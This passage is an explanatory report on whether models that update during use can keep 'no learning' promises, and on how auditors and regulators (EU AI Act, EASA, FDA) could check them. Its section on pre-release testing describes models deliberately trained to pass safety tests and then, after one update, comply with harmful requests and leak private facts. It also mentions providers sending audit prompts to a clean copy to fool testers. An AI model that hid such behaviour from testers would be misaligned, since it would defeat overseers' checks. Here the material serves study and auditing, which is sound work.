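Tent changes numbers loaded from the released file, but only in the server's memory. The file on disk stays the same until the operator saves over it. The operator has good reason to save the changes, because a restart would otherwise erase the classifier's adaptations. If the operator saves them to a second file and loads both, the stored-weights promise remains literally true but gives the customer no useful information. In-Cell Learning relies on the same difference between the file and the served model.

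The objection to the frozen transformer's "yes" for running weights comes from Dherin and colleagues, who showed that any context has the same effect as some change to an MLP's weights. But many different changes would have that effect. In the earlier example, the matrix $(2, 4)$ had to return 4 instead of 2 for the vector $(1, 0)$. Adding $(2, 0)$ achieves this, and so does adding any other pair that starts with 2, such as $(2, 7)$. The paper's formula gives the smallest change, but the server never makes any of them. The objection therefore fails if the promise is about the numbers the server holds.

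A system can keep that promise and still learn, though. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate the learning algorithms that people normally run by changing weights. They demonstrated this by converting a network that learned by gradient descent into one with fixed weights.

The one-weight model from the beginning shows how this is possible. A larger network could keep $w$ as the activity of one of its units instead of as the strength of a connection. Fixed connections would then calculate

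$$w + 0.02\,(9 - 3w) \times 3$$

and feed the result back to the same unit. Starting from 2, the activity becomes 2.18, exactly as in the training step. The 0.02 never changes, and neither does any other weight.

A provider who promised only that a model's "weights" would not change could still let the model train its biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) proves that wide recurrent networks with fixed random weights can, with high probability, closely approximate the behaviour of a broad class of systems over a limited time when only their biases are trained.

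The dispute over the delta-rule layer is about what to call its matrix. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* describes it as a matrix-shaped hidden state that can also be interpreted as the synaptic weights of a network. Kim and Kothari treat it as a memory state that evolves while the learned parameters stay fixed. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026), by contrast, groups DeltaNet and Titans with systems that write history into something learnable instead of leaving it in the activations of a fixed model.

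If calling the delta-rule layer's matrix a hidden state were enough to keep a promise not to change weights while running, changes to ordinary weights would qualify too. Tandon and colleagues write that TTT-E2E can be viewed as a recurrent network whose hidden state is the MLP weights it rewrites. The promise is useful only if it covers every number used this way, whatever the designers call it, and the delta-rule layer would then break it by updating its matrix.

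### Update rules

The update-rule promise is harder to define because, as Dherin and colleagues pointed out, any series of additions counts as gradient descent on some loss. By that standard, a shop till that adds up the day's sales is training. The promise therefore has to refer to a loss that someone chose for a purpose, and a frozen transformer normally meets that version. But some transformers may learn in training to reduce an error as they process input, as von Oswald and colleagues' small models did.

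Tent raises the opposite problem. It reduces uncertainty, measured as entropy, which can make its errors worse, so a provider could plausibly say that it doesn't use an error-reducing rule. Tent still gets a "no" in the table because its designers chose to reduce entropy in the hope of reducing errors.

Gradient ascent is an even easier way to satisfy the wording of the promise. Liu and colleagues trained LaCT models with it, and the text those models read still changes their fast weights and their later answers. A customer cares much less about the direction of an update than about whether her text affects what the model does next.

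### Carry-over

Whether a frozen transformer keeps the carry-over promise depends on the software around it. A chatbot with frozen weights breaks the promise if it keeps notes on its users. *Sensi* (2026) describes a game-playing agent with frozen parameters that records its findings in an external database. The software puts these findings back into the context at every turn, so they survive after the original text has left the context window. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts this as continual learning, because its definition for language-model agents covers updates to the model's parameters, to the lasting memories and skills kept outside the model, or to both.

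The promise holds for Titans and TTT-E2E only if the reset covers everything that changed. Titans' forgetting gate cannot replace a reset, because it may not open when a new customer arrives. Even when it opens completely, the update sets the memory equal to the momentum, which can still contain traces of the earlier text. A TTT-E2E server has to restore the MLPs and also clear the attention cache, which holds the latest 8,000 tokens word for word.

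Resets can also slow training and limit how much a model improves. Tandon and colleagues excluded documents shorter than 8,000 tokens from their training data because packing several into one sequence would have required a reset at each boundary, which slowed training on their hardware. They also cite work on a robot that adapted to video of its own workstation, where the improvement was much larger without resets. A provider whose customers do similar work every day would have the same incentive to skip resets.

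### Whose history?

Every system in the table can satisfy the fixed-function promise. If a TTT-E2E model reads the same text again from the same starting point, with the same update schedule, it ends up with the same weights and next-token probabilities, apart from rounding. A classifier that never resets also satisfies the promise, provided that "full history" means every picture it has processed since release, whoever sent it.

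A customer knows only her own part of that history. She may submit the same picture on Monday and on Friday and get different answers because thousands of other customers' pictures arrived in between, so the system is not a fixed function of anything she can see. For a model with a complete reset, the relevant history is the current session, which she can see in full if the provider shows her any hidden instructions.

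The promise does rule out the provider quietly retraining the model, editing its weights, or changing how often it updates, because the same history would then lead to different probabilities.

### The case that the guarantee is empty

Only a system that ignores its input can keep the influence promise, and such a system would be useless. Each of the other promises allows some kind of learning. A provider can keep the stored weights fixed and serve a retrained copy, or keep the running weights fixed and use a network like Cotter and Conwell's. A model can keep the carry-over promise while learning throughout a session that lasts a year. The fixed-function promise even allows ordinary training, because a training program that starts from the same numbers and processes the same data in the same order will produce the same model. On this view, no promise that a useful system can keep rules out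 learning.

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that training and testing are the same thing in continual learning, since all past experience is training and all future experience is a test. Behrouz and colleagues go further in *Nested Learning*. They define memory as any change that input causes in a network, and learning as the process of acquiring useful memory. By that definition, every model keeps learning for as long as it is in use, though what it learns may not last. They also describe pretraining as in-context learning with the entire training set as the context.

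### The case that it is sound

These arguments show that "learning" is too broad a word for a promise, but a provider may still have something definite to promise. Control engineers had a similar argument about the word "adaptive" in the 1960s. Every controller adapts in some sense, but once engineers agree on a point of view, they can determine how far a particular controller adapts. *Nested Learning* itself draws a distinction that a contract could use. Behrouz and colleagues call test-time training a form of in-context learning because what the model acquires is lost once the context is gone, and they contrast this with knowledge that moves into the slower-changing parts of a model.

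The fixed update rule also supports the guarantee. TTT-E2E's released weights and the rule in its software together determine the output probabilities after any text. The weights after 50,000 tokens differ from the released ones, but they follow from the released ones and the text, just as the contents of a KV cache do. A tester who examines the released weights and the update rule therefore examines the whole function, which does not change while the model runs.

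On its own, this argument is too broad, because it also applies to a classifier that adapts forever, which is a fixed function of its history too. The two systems differ in how much history can affect the output. With a complete reset, the output depends only on the current session, so a tester can try sessions like those customers will have. Without one, the relevant history grows as long as the system is in service, and within weeks it is longer than anything a tester could have tried. The fixed rule therefore makes the promise meaningful only when combined with a complete reset.

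A provider could make a promise of "no learning" precise by stating which variables it covers, how long it lasts and when the variables are reset. For example, it could promise that from release until the next numbered version, every session will start with the same slow weights, fast weights, momentum and caches, no session will exceed 128,000 tokens, and nothing a user enters will affect a later session. TTT-E2E and Titans can meet this promise if the operator enforces these conditions, and so can a frozen transformer. A classifier that never resets cannot, and neither can a frozen chatbot that keeps notes between sessions. The promise therefore rules out some systems, but not according to whether their weights are frozen.

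Leaving out any of these details would weaken the promise. If it named only the weights, it would miss the momentum in Titans. If it gave no time period, it would leave unclear whether it covers retraining. *Position* describes providers who retrain at intervals as treating deployment as a series of separate problems. Their model may learn nothing between versions while the customer's text goes into the next version's training data.

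The timing of updates matters too, and a technical definition of learning may leave out updates that a customer cares about. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes an architecture for learning during use, reserves its strictest category for updates that are used in a further attempt at the same unsolved problem. Tent's updates, which help with later pictures, need not qualify, but they are exactly the kind that would worry a customer concerned about carry-over.

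The safety tester needs the limit on session length because a model can deteriorate within a single session. Luo and colleagues' models did so with no carry-over between sessions, and tests on sessions of 16,000 tokens would have missed nearly all of the damage. A law firm that shares a model with its rivals could do without the limit, since it is concerned with what reaches other people's sessions.

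A provider that resets the model after each session can accurately promise "no carry-over between sessions", but this is narrower than "no learning". During a session, the model may still pick up a new notation, or a false belief that its user has typed in, and act on it until the reset. By most definitions researchers use, it has then learned something. A customer who read "no learning" might reasonably expect the model to behave the same way at the end of a long conversation as at the beginning.

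## How could anyone check that nothing has been learned?

A provider's promise that nothing carries over between sessions is about the memory of its servers. Customers cannot see that memory and can only send prompts and compare the answers. An auditor with the model file can recalculate those answers, and one with access to the servers can inspect the numbers that produced them. More access gives stronger evidence, but no single check covers all six promises a provider could make.

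### Testing a reset from outside

A customer can test for carry-over using only a chat window. She asks a set of questions, each in a new session, and records the answers. Then she uses the system for something unrelated, ends those sessions, and asks the same questions again, each in a new session. If the reset is complete, the two sets of answers should match.

The more prompts a tester uses, the rarer the effect she can find. If carry-over changes the answers to 1 per cent of prompts, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen prompts all miss it is $0.99^n$, which is about 5 per cent when $n$ is 300. About 300 prompts therefore give her a 95 per cent chance of seeing the effect at least once. For an effect on one prompt in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 prompts to have the same chance.

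This arithmetic assumes that the test prompts resemble those that would reveal carry-over. A system that had kept another client's password might answer 300 general-knowledge questions exactly as before. The tester should therefore enter something distinctive during the unrelated use, such as an invented name, and ask about it afterwards. This can still miss learning, because TTT-E2E's updates improved its predictions without preserving the pass keys hidden in the text. If the provider reveals the model's output probabilities, the tester can look for changes too small to alter an answer. The unrelated use must also be long enough to trigger an update, which takes about 1,000 tokens in TTT-E2E.

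Anyone checking whether a model has learned should compare its answers one by one, because a total score can stay the same while many answers change. In *Select-TTT*'s tests on long chat histories, the original Llama model and its In-Place TTT version had almost the same average score. But the In-Place version scored higher on questions about time (20.3 per cent against 16.5) and lower on questions about facts that had changed during the chats (47.4 against 50.0).

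A dishonest provider could recognize a published set of test prompts and send them to a clean copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers this trick in a related problem, where a customer suspects a provider of serving a cheaper model than the one she pays for. Its method compares the provider's one-token answers with those from a copy the customer trusts, and needs at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. The same comparison could reveal carry-over if the trusted copy had just been reset, but the customer would have to write new prompts for each audit.

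### Why a frozen model can fail the test

Even a model with frozen weights often gives different answers to the same prompt, because the software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Setting an option called temperature to zero makes it always take the most probable token, which ought to produce the same answer every time.

A model whose weights stay fixed can still give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when it was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. A customer who checked for learning by comparing whole answers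 would wrongly conclude that the model was learning.

The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can change the rounding in one customer's answer, although none of their text gets into it.

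Rounding changes the choice of token only when two candidates are almost tied. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", after which the texts could differ further. In a fast-weight model, rounding differences also enter the fast weights and can affect later tokens that way, much as they do through a transformer's KV cache.

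Thinking Machines removed the variation by making the order of addition independent of the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that this method slows every request, even when few need exact repetition. Processing requests one at a time would also work, but a server could then handle far fewer of them.

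LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the radix cache, a form of prefix caching, as a second source of variation. With it, an earlier request can slightly change the rounding in a later one that begins with the same text. A literal promise that no session ever affects a later one would then be false even for a frozen transformer, though only in the last digits of its calculations, so a workable promise has to allow for differences of that size.

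If the tester cannot get a server without this noise, she has to measure the noise first by asking her questions twice with nothing in between. Suppose noise alone changes 2 per cent of the answers and carry-over raises that to 3 per cent. She would need about 5,300 prompts with the unrelated use and as many without it to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Short answers reduce the problem because rounding has fewer chances to change which token is chosen. The answers about Feynman would all have been the same if the software had cut them off at 100 tokens.

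### Recalculating a session

An auditor who has the model file can replay a session and check whether the released model would have given the same answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this despite rounding differences. The provider and the auditor use the same seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, so both should pick the same tokens. In the paper's tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

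For the rest, the method measures how close the choice was. The software gives each candidate token a score, which is the model's rating plus a random number determined by the seed, and picks the token with the highest score. If the auditor's calculation gives 5.4 to one token and 5.2 to another, and the provider's server picked the second, rounding might explain the difference, but it probably wouldn't explain a gap of 3. Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps almost perfectly distinguished a model from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When the researchers allowed for different types of chip, it was difficult to detect whether one of the models was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

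For a fast-weight model, the auditor would also replay the updates, starting from the released state and following the provider's update schedule. If the server's answers fit the replay, whatever the server kept from earlier sessions had little effect on this one. This tests the carry-over promise more directly than asking the same questions twice, because the auditor knows what the answers should have been. She needs the whole session, including any hidden instructions the provider added. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated the method on ordinary transformers, so their results do not show how much rounding differences would build up over many inner-loop updates.

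Companies that keep their weights secret will not give customers the file, but *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a cryptographic alternative. The provider first commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, in a form it cannot change later. It then proves that an answer came from that configuration, to within set tolerances, without revealing the weights or even the number of layers. Earlier proofs were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove one answer of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters. With a fast-weight model, the provider would also have to commit to the starting state and the update rule. Otherwise it could start a session from weights that another customer's text had changed.

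### Hashing everything that can change

An auditor with access to the servers can start by checking the model file's hash, a fingerprint of its contents. If it matches the published hash, the stored weights are the ones that testers examined, but the match doesn't show whether the running model has changed. In *In-Cell Learning*, the served model had taken in new facts while its official file stayed the same. In-Place TTT changes the running weights as part of normal operation. Feng and colleagues load an ordinary MLP matrix from the file and update only the running copy with each chunk of text, so the file's hash stays the same however many conversations the model has.

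An auditor needs a list of everything the system can write to. The fast weights are the obvious entry, but most designs have other writable state too.

| System | What can change during use |
|---|---|
| Delta-rule layer | The matrices, and any copies saved for prefix caching |
| Titans | The memory's weights, its momentum and the attention cache |
| LaCT with an elastic anchor | The fast weights, the anchor, the importance estimates and the attention cache |
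| TTT-E2E | The updated MLPs, the attention cache and any tokens waiting for the next update |
| Tent | The scales, shifts and signal statistics in the normalization layers |
| Chatbot with notes | The KV cache and the database of notes |

The tokens waiting for an update in TTT-E2E are easy to overlook. With batches of 1,000 tokens, a session of 2,600 tokens ends with 600 still waiting. If the reset restored the weights but left those tokens in place, 60 per cent of the text in the next customer's first update would come from the previous customer.

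With a complete inventory, the auditor can hash all of this state at the start of every session and check that the result is always the same. A reset copies stored numbers instead of recalculating them, so rounding doesn't affect the hash, and a difference of even one bit points to a fault. The amount of data is manageable. At two bytes each, the 109 million fast weights in Kimi K3 take up about 220 megabytes per session, a tiny fraction of the model file.

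The hash of the model's weights changes with the first update of a session, as it should. It cannot show how large the change was or what caused it, because altering one bit and retraining the whole model both produce a different hash. To confirm that a later state came only from the released model and the customer's text, the auditor has to recalculate that state from them and allow for rounding differences.

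An inventory protects against carry-over only if it is complete and covers every server that answers customers. The operator could also copy the fast weights elsewhere before the reset and reload them after the check. And the hashes do not cover conversations the provider stores for later training.

### Switching the updates off

Setting the inner loop's learning rate to zero would fix the weights and make checking simpler, but this easy software change produces a different model. A delta-rule layer starts with an all-zero matrix, so with a write strength of zero it returns zero for every query, as if the layer had been removed. A TTT layer would process every token with its starting weights, which the outer loop trained as a starting point for updates. The earlier one-weight example showed how badly such weights can perform without the update.

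Hu made the clearest measurement by switching off the updates in two finished TTT-Linear models, and perplexity more than quadrupled. In most other published comparisons, the researchers instead trained a separate model to work without updates. When Tandon and colleagues did this for TTT-E2E and for a design in the style of LaCT, the loss was only slightly higher than with updates. Developers can therefore build a good model of this kind without updates, at least for texts of 8,000 tokens. These results don't show that switching off the updates in a finished TTT-E2E model would do as little harm. Di Nepi and colleagues removed the whole memory from their version of Titans, which differs from both switching off the updates and training without them.

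Designs that start from a finished transformer are an exception, since the operator can go back to the original. On long chat histories, the original Qwen3-4B did slightly better than its In-Place TTT version. On LoCoMo, the other set of long conversations in *Select-TTT*, the original Llama model scored 39.6 per cent and the updating version 38.9, while for Qwen the updating version was ahead by 0.3 points. *Select-TTT* also compares two copies of Qwen3-4B that were given the same further training. On the chat histories, the copy with updates scored 35.6 per cent and the copy without them 35.0. An operator who used In-Place TTT for long conversations could give it up with little loss in performance, though Feng and colleagues found larger gains on RULER.

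Liu and colleagues found that extra updates also do harm, so the number of updates is as much a part of the model as its weights. A provider that changes this number, or turns the updates off to satisfy a customer, needs to test the result as a new model.

### What tests before release can certify

Safety testers mostly work by sending prompts and reading the answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that such testing cannot certify how a model will behave after even one update. They call a model aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers on a list covering particular questions, and robust to a set of training data if it stays aligned after one gradient step of any size on that data. They showed that, under mild mathematical conditions, for any list and any training data, an aligned model is not necessarily robust, and no amount of questioning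 before the update can establish that it is.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute exactly the same function and still respond differently to a gradient step. A model with two weights shows how:

$$f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$$

With both weights at 1, the model returns its input unchanged. It does the same with $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by their outputs. We then train each version for one step on the input 1 with the correct answer 0, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.01. The error is 1 in both cases. The gradient for each weight is the error times the input times the other weight, so a large weight causes a large change in the other.

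| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Output before | Gradients | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.98 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (0.1, 10) | (9.999, 0) | 0 |

The first version has barely changed, and the second now returns 0 for every input. With a more lopsided pair, $(20, 0.05)$, the output would go from 1 to about $-3$. Someone could choose the weights to produce any output below 0.98 after the update without changing the output before it. The theorem itself applies to larger networks, with at least two units in the middle layer, where the designer can choose a particular input and make the updated model return any value for it.

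A tester who could see the weights would see the difference between $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. She could also run the update and question the model again. The theorem only rules out relying on questions asked before the update.

Bakman and colleagues also trained real language models to behave well until an update and badly after it. The table shows percentages for the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model and for the versions they altered, before and after one gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples.

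| Measure | Original, before | Original, after | Altered, before | Altered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97.5 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 8.5 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 58.8 | 58.2 | 54.9 | 6.2 |
| Score for revealing private facts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Whether the altered models failed the safety tests after an update depended on the kind of update. After a step on mathematics problems instead, the altered Llama model still responded safely to 92.3 per cent of the harmful requests. With steps a tenth of the size, the team could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards. Unlike the theorem's models, these did not exactly match the originals, so a thorough enough set of questions might have exposed them. But whoever makes such a model can train it to pass any test that is already public.

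The theorem shows that such models can exist but doesn't show that they are common. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces one, and their original Llama model hardly changed after a single step. They suspect that milder versions, in which behaviour gets worse after many harmless updates, may occur naturally.

The theorem also matters less for updates within a session. The text the model reads causes those updates, so a tester can include them in the test by giving TTT-E2E several thousand tokens before asking her questions. She cannot try every text, but that is also true when testing a frozen transformer. The theorem matters most if testers use prompts too short to trigger an update, or if they test a copy with the updates switched off. It also matters for a system that never resets, because its future updates depend on customer inputs that do not yet exist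 when the test is run.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that test-time updates can weaken a language model's safety training, even when nobody designed the model to fail. Safety tests therefore need to cover the model after it has updated. A tester can pause a long session, save the model's state, ask safety questions and then restore that state, as Luo and colleagues did when they measured loss. If the provider won't let her save the state, she can replay the same text before each question, which takes much more computation.

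### Limiting what an update can change

Developers can also try to make the updates themselves safer. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, do this for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. While the model learns the new examples, a penalty discourages it from giving different output probabilities from a frozen reference copy. The weight on the penalty, $\beta$, depends on a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1:

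$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\, s$$

The ordinary loss gets the remaining weight, $1 - \beta$. If $\beta$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the ordinary loss gets 90 per cent of the weight for a harmless example with a score of 0, while training on an example with a score of 1 mostly keeps the model as it was. The score comes either from a second language model that judges the answers or from a simple classifier that reads the reference copy's internal signals before that copy writes anything.

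Goel and colleagues tested the method on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models complied with about 97 per cent of harmful requests. With the adaptive penalty, they complied with 2 to 9 per cent. With an earlier method that constrains every example equally, they complied with 4 to 14 per cent. Most of the protection therefore came from having a constraint at all, and adjusting it to the risk helped less.

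These tests all involved fine-tuning rather than a model that updates itself while reading. To use the method in an inner loop, the server would have to keep a frozen copy and calculate a risk score for every update, which would take time and memory. Developers would probably also have to include the penalty in the outer loop, since models trained for one kind of update tend to do worse with another. Dynamic evaluation and the elastic version of LaCT already pull the weights back towards a reference, but their designers were trying to prevent forgetting and did not measure safety.

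A simpler safeguard would be to test each update on a fixed set of safety questions and reject it if the answers get worse, as Luo and colleagues did with passages of real writing. That check could miss damage on questions outside the set. Goel and colleagues' penalty has a similar gap because it compares the two copies only on the training examples. Bakman and colleagues triggered harmful answers with a step that contained no harmful requests.

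## What do rules for systems that learn after release require?

Regulators have to decide which systems people may start using, but questions asked before release cannot guarantee how a model will behave after later updates. The European Union lets a high-risk system keep learning if its provider has worked out the changes in advance. The EU's aviation agency limited its 2024 guidance to models that stay frozen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. No authority has ruled on whether a fast-weight update counts as learning under any of these rules, so applying them to a particular design takes interpretation.

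### What counts as adaptive in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes adaptiveness as self-learning that allows a system to change while in use. Because of the word "may", a frozen model is also an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

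The European Law Institute has discussed a broad reading, in which a chatbot is adaptive because its answers take account of earlier turns in the conversation. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) reject this reading in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In their view, earlier turns and ChatGPT's notes about its users change only the model's input. They call a model adaptive only if the data it processes in use modify the model itself. They accept that the notes might count as adapting the AI system, which also includes the software around the model.

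TTT-E2E is adaptive by that test, even if the operator resets it after every session, because the text it reads modifies its MLP weights. The test gives no clear answer for a delta-rule layer, because some researchers call its matrix a memory state and others call it weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues count fine-tuning as modifying a model because it changes the weights, but they don't count steering the model through its activations. A fast-weight matrix has something in common with both weights and activations.

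The AI Act applies to both adaptive and frozen systems, so whether a system is said to learn matters less. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Those requirements will apply from late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

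The Act's definitions of data fit fast weights badly. Training data are used to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", while input data are the basis for its output. A text that TTT-E2E reads is input data, and arguably also training data. If it were both, the provider of a high-risk system might have to apply the Act's data governance requirements to text that its customers have not yet written. Treating a session's text as input data alone would be more workable, at least where the fast weights disappear at the reset.

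### Changes worked out in advance

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must have assessed the changes as well as determined them.

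A fast-weight model that resets completely should satisfy this rule easily. Its provider can argue that the system never changes, since every session starts from the same state and follows the same update rule. If an authority regarded each update as a change, the provider could document the update rule, the update schedule, the reset and a limit on session length. The provider would also need test results from the end of long sessions, where Luo and colleagues' models did worst.

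The requirement is harder to meet for a classifier that keeps adapting throughout its service. Its provider can also write down the update rule, but Article 43(4) covers changes to "performance", which the update rule alone does not determine. In the RDumb tests, ETA improved accuracy on the easy runs but collapsed on the medium ones. A provider who had assessed only the easy runs would not have foreseen the collapse.

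CERRE reads the exception similarly. Online learning may not need reassessment if the provider anticipated and assessed the resulting changes in performance and those changes stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A provider could try to enforce such a limit by regularly checking the classifier on labelled pictures and restoring the released weights when accuracy falls too low.

Pacchiardi and colleagues are more doubtful. A provider could in principle calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and show that the model would still comply at that limit. But they know of no technique that does this for current models and are sceptical that one will appear soon. Bakman and colleagues' theorem supports their doubt by showing that two models with identical outputs can react very differently to the same gradient step. Resetting a model after every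 1,000 steps limits the number of updates that can build up, but not their effect on its behaviour.

An approved change to one system can also cause problems in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarms may work less well, because the scores no longer mean quite the same thing as when the second system was validated. If the first system adapted with every patient, the scores could shift continuously. A fast-weight model that reset between patients would not cause this drift.

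Article 15(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. A hiring system that retrained on its own past selections would create this kind of feedback loop. TTT-E2E can form such a loop within one session by training on text it has just written. It is unclear whether the next batch of tokens counts as a "future operation", but a cautious provider would assume it does and skip updates on generated text.

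CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Kimi K3 and the Qwen models are general-purpose, so a change to them can't be judged against a single intended purpose. For such models, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much a modified model's behaviour has changed to decide whether it counts as a new model, with its own duties under the Act.

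One measure gives each version of the model a level in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lvert C_i^{\text{original}} - C_i^{\text{altered}} \rvert$$

Suppose a month of adaptation lowers one level by 0.5, and the next month lowers it by another 0.5. Each month's change has a distance of 0.5, but the model ends up at a distance of 1 from its released version. The team chose this formula partly because changes in the same direction add up. An authority with a threshold of 0.8 would need to compare the model with its released version. If the authority compared each month only with the previous one, the model could move any distance without crossing the threshold.

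The other measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement), compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two versions choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose both versions answer ten four-option questions with complete certainty. Each gets eight right, but they miss different questions, so they agree on six and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.6. The expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8$ for right answers plus $0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$ for wrong ones, or about 0.65. CAPA is therefore about $-0.15$, where 1 would mean identical, fully certain answers. But both versions scored 80 per cent, so their capability levels would be the same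 if the questions were equally hard.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability levels for general-purpose models because these levels capture broad changes. That choice suits a regulator concerned with what a model can do. It would not help a law firm worried about confidentiality, because a model could remember one of the firm's opinions without its capability level changing in any domain. The study leaves policymakers to set thresholds for both measures.

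Direct measurement takes a lot of testing, so the study also considers proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computation and data used in a modification. For a model that resets, these would overstate the change. Over a million sessions of 128,000 tokens each, TTT-E2E would take about 128 million gradient steps, but the next session would still begin from the released weights. A sensible proxy would count only the updates since the last reset.

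### Frozen models in aviation

The AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now extending to cover AI. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published as Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024, covers "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and explicitly excludes online learning.

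The exclusion fits EASA's general method, which it calls learning assurance. Applicants must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model works on data not used in training. If learning continued in flight, nobody could have checked that part of the process. EASA is cautious even about frozen models, and initially planned to accept no supervised-learning components at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft equipment.

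A camera system that guides landings and uses Tent to adjust to fog would fall outside Issue 2 because its parameters would keep changing after approval. The manufacturer would have no agreed way to show that the system was safe, although the guidance does not ban it.

A fast-weight version that reset before each landing is harder to classify. The manufacturer could say that the model file and the update rule were both frozen at approval. But Issue 2 describes learning as an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters using a cost function, and the inner loop of a TTT layer does this while the aircraft is flying. By that description, TTT layers and TTT-E2E look like online learning. A delta-rule layer would be easier to present as a frozen model with a memory, although its update is also a gradient step.

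Even if EASA accepted that argument, the manufacturer would still have to define the conditions in which the component may operate. For a fast-weight model, those conditions should include how long it can run between resets, since the same image may produce different outputs after a minute of running and after an hour.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and EASA expects to add reinforcement learning and generative models later. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2, so the proposal is probably still limited to frozen models.

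In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Neither addition means EASA has accepted learning in flight. Developers can train an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. A frozen X-ray classifier is locked, and one that runs Tent is adaptive.

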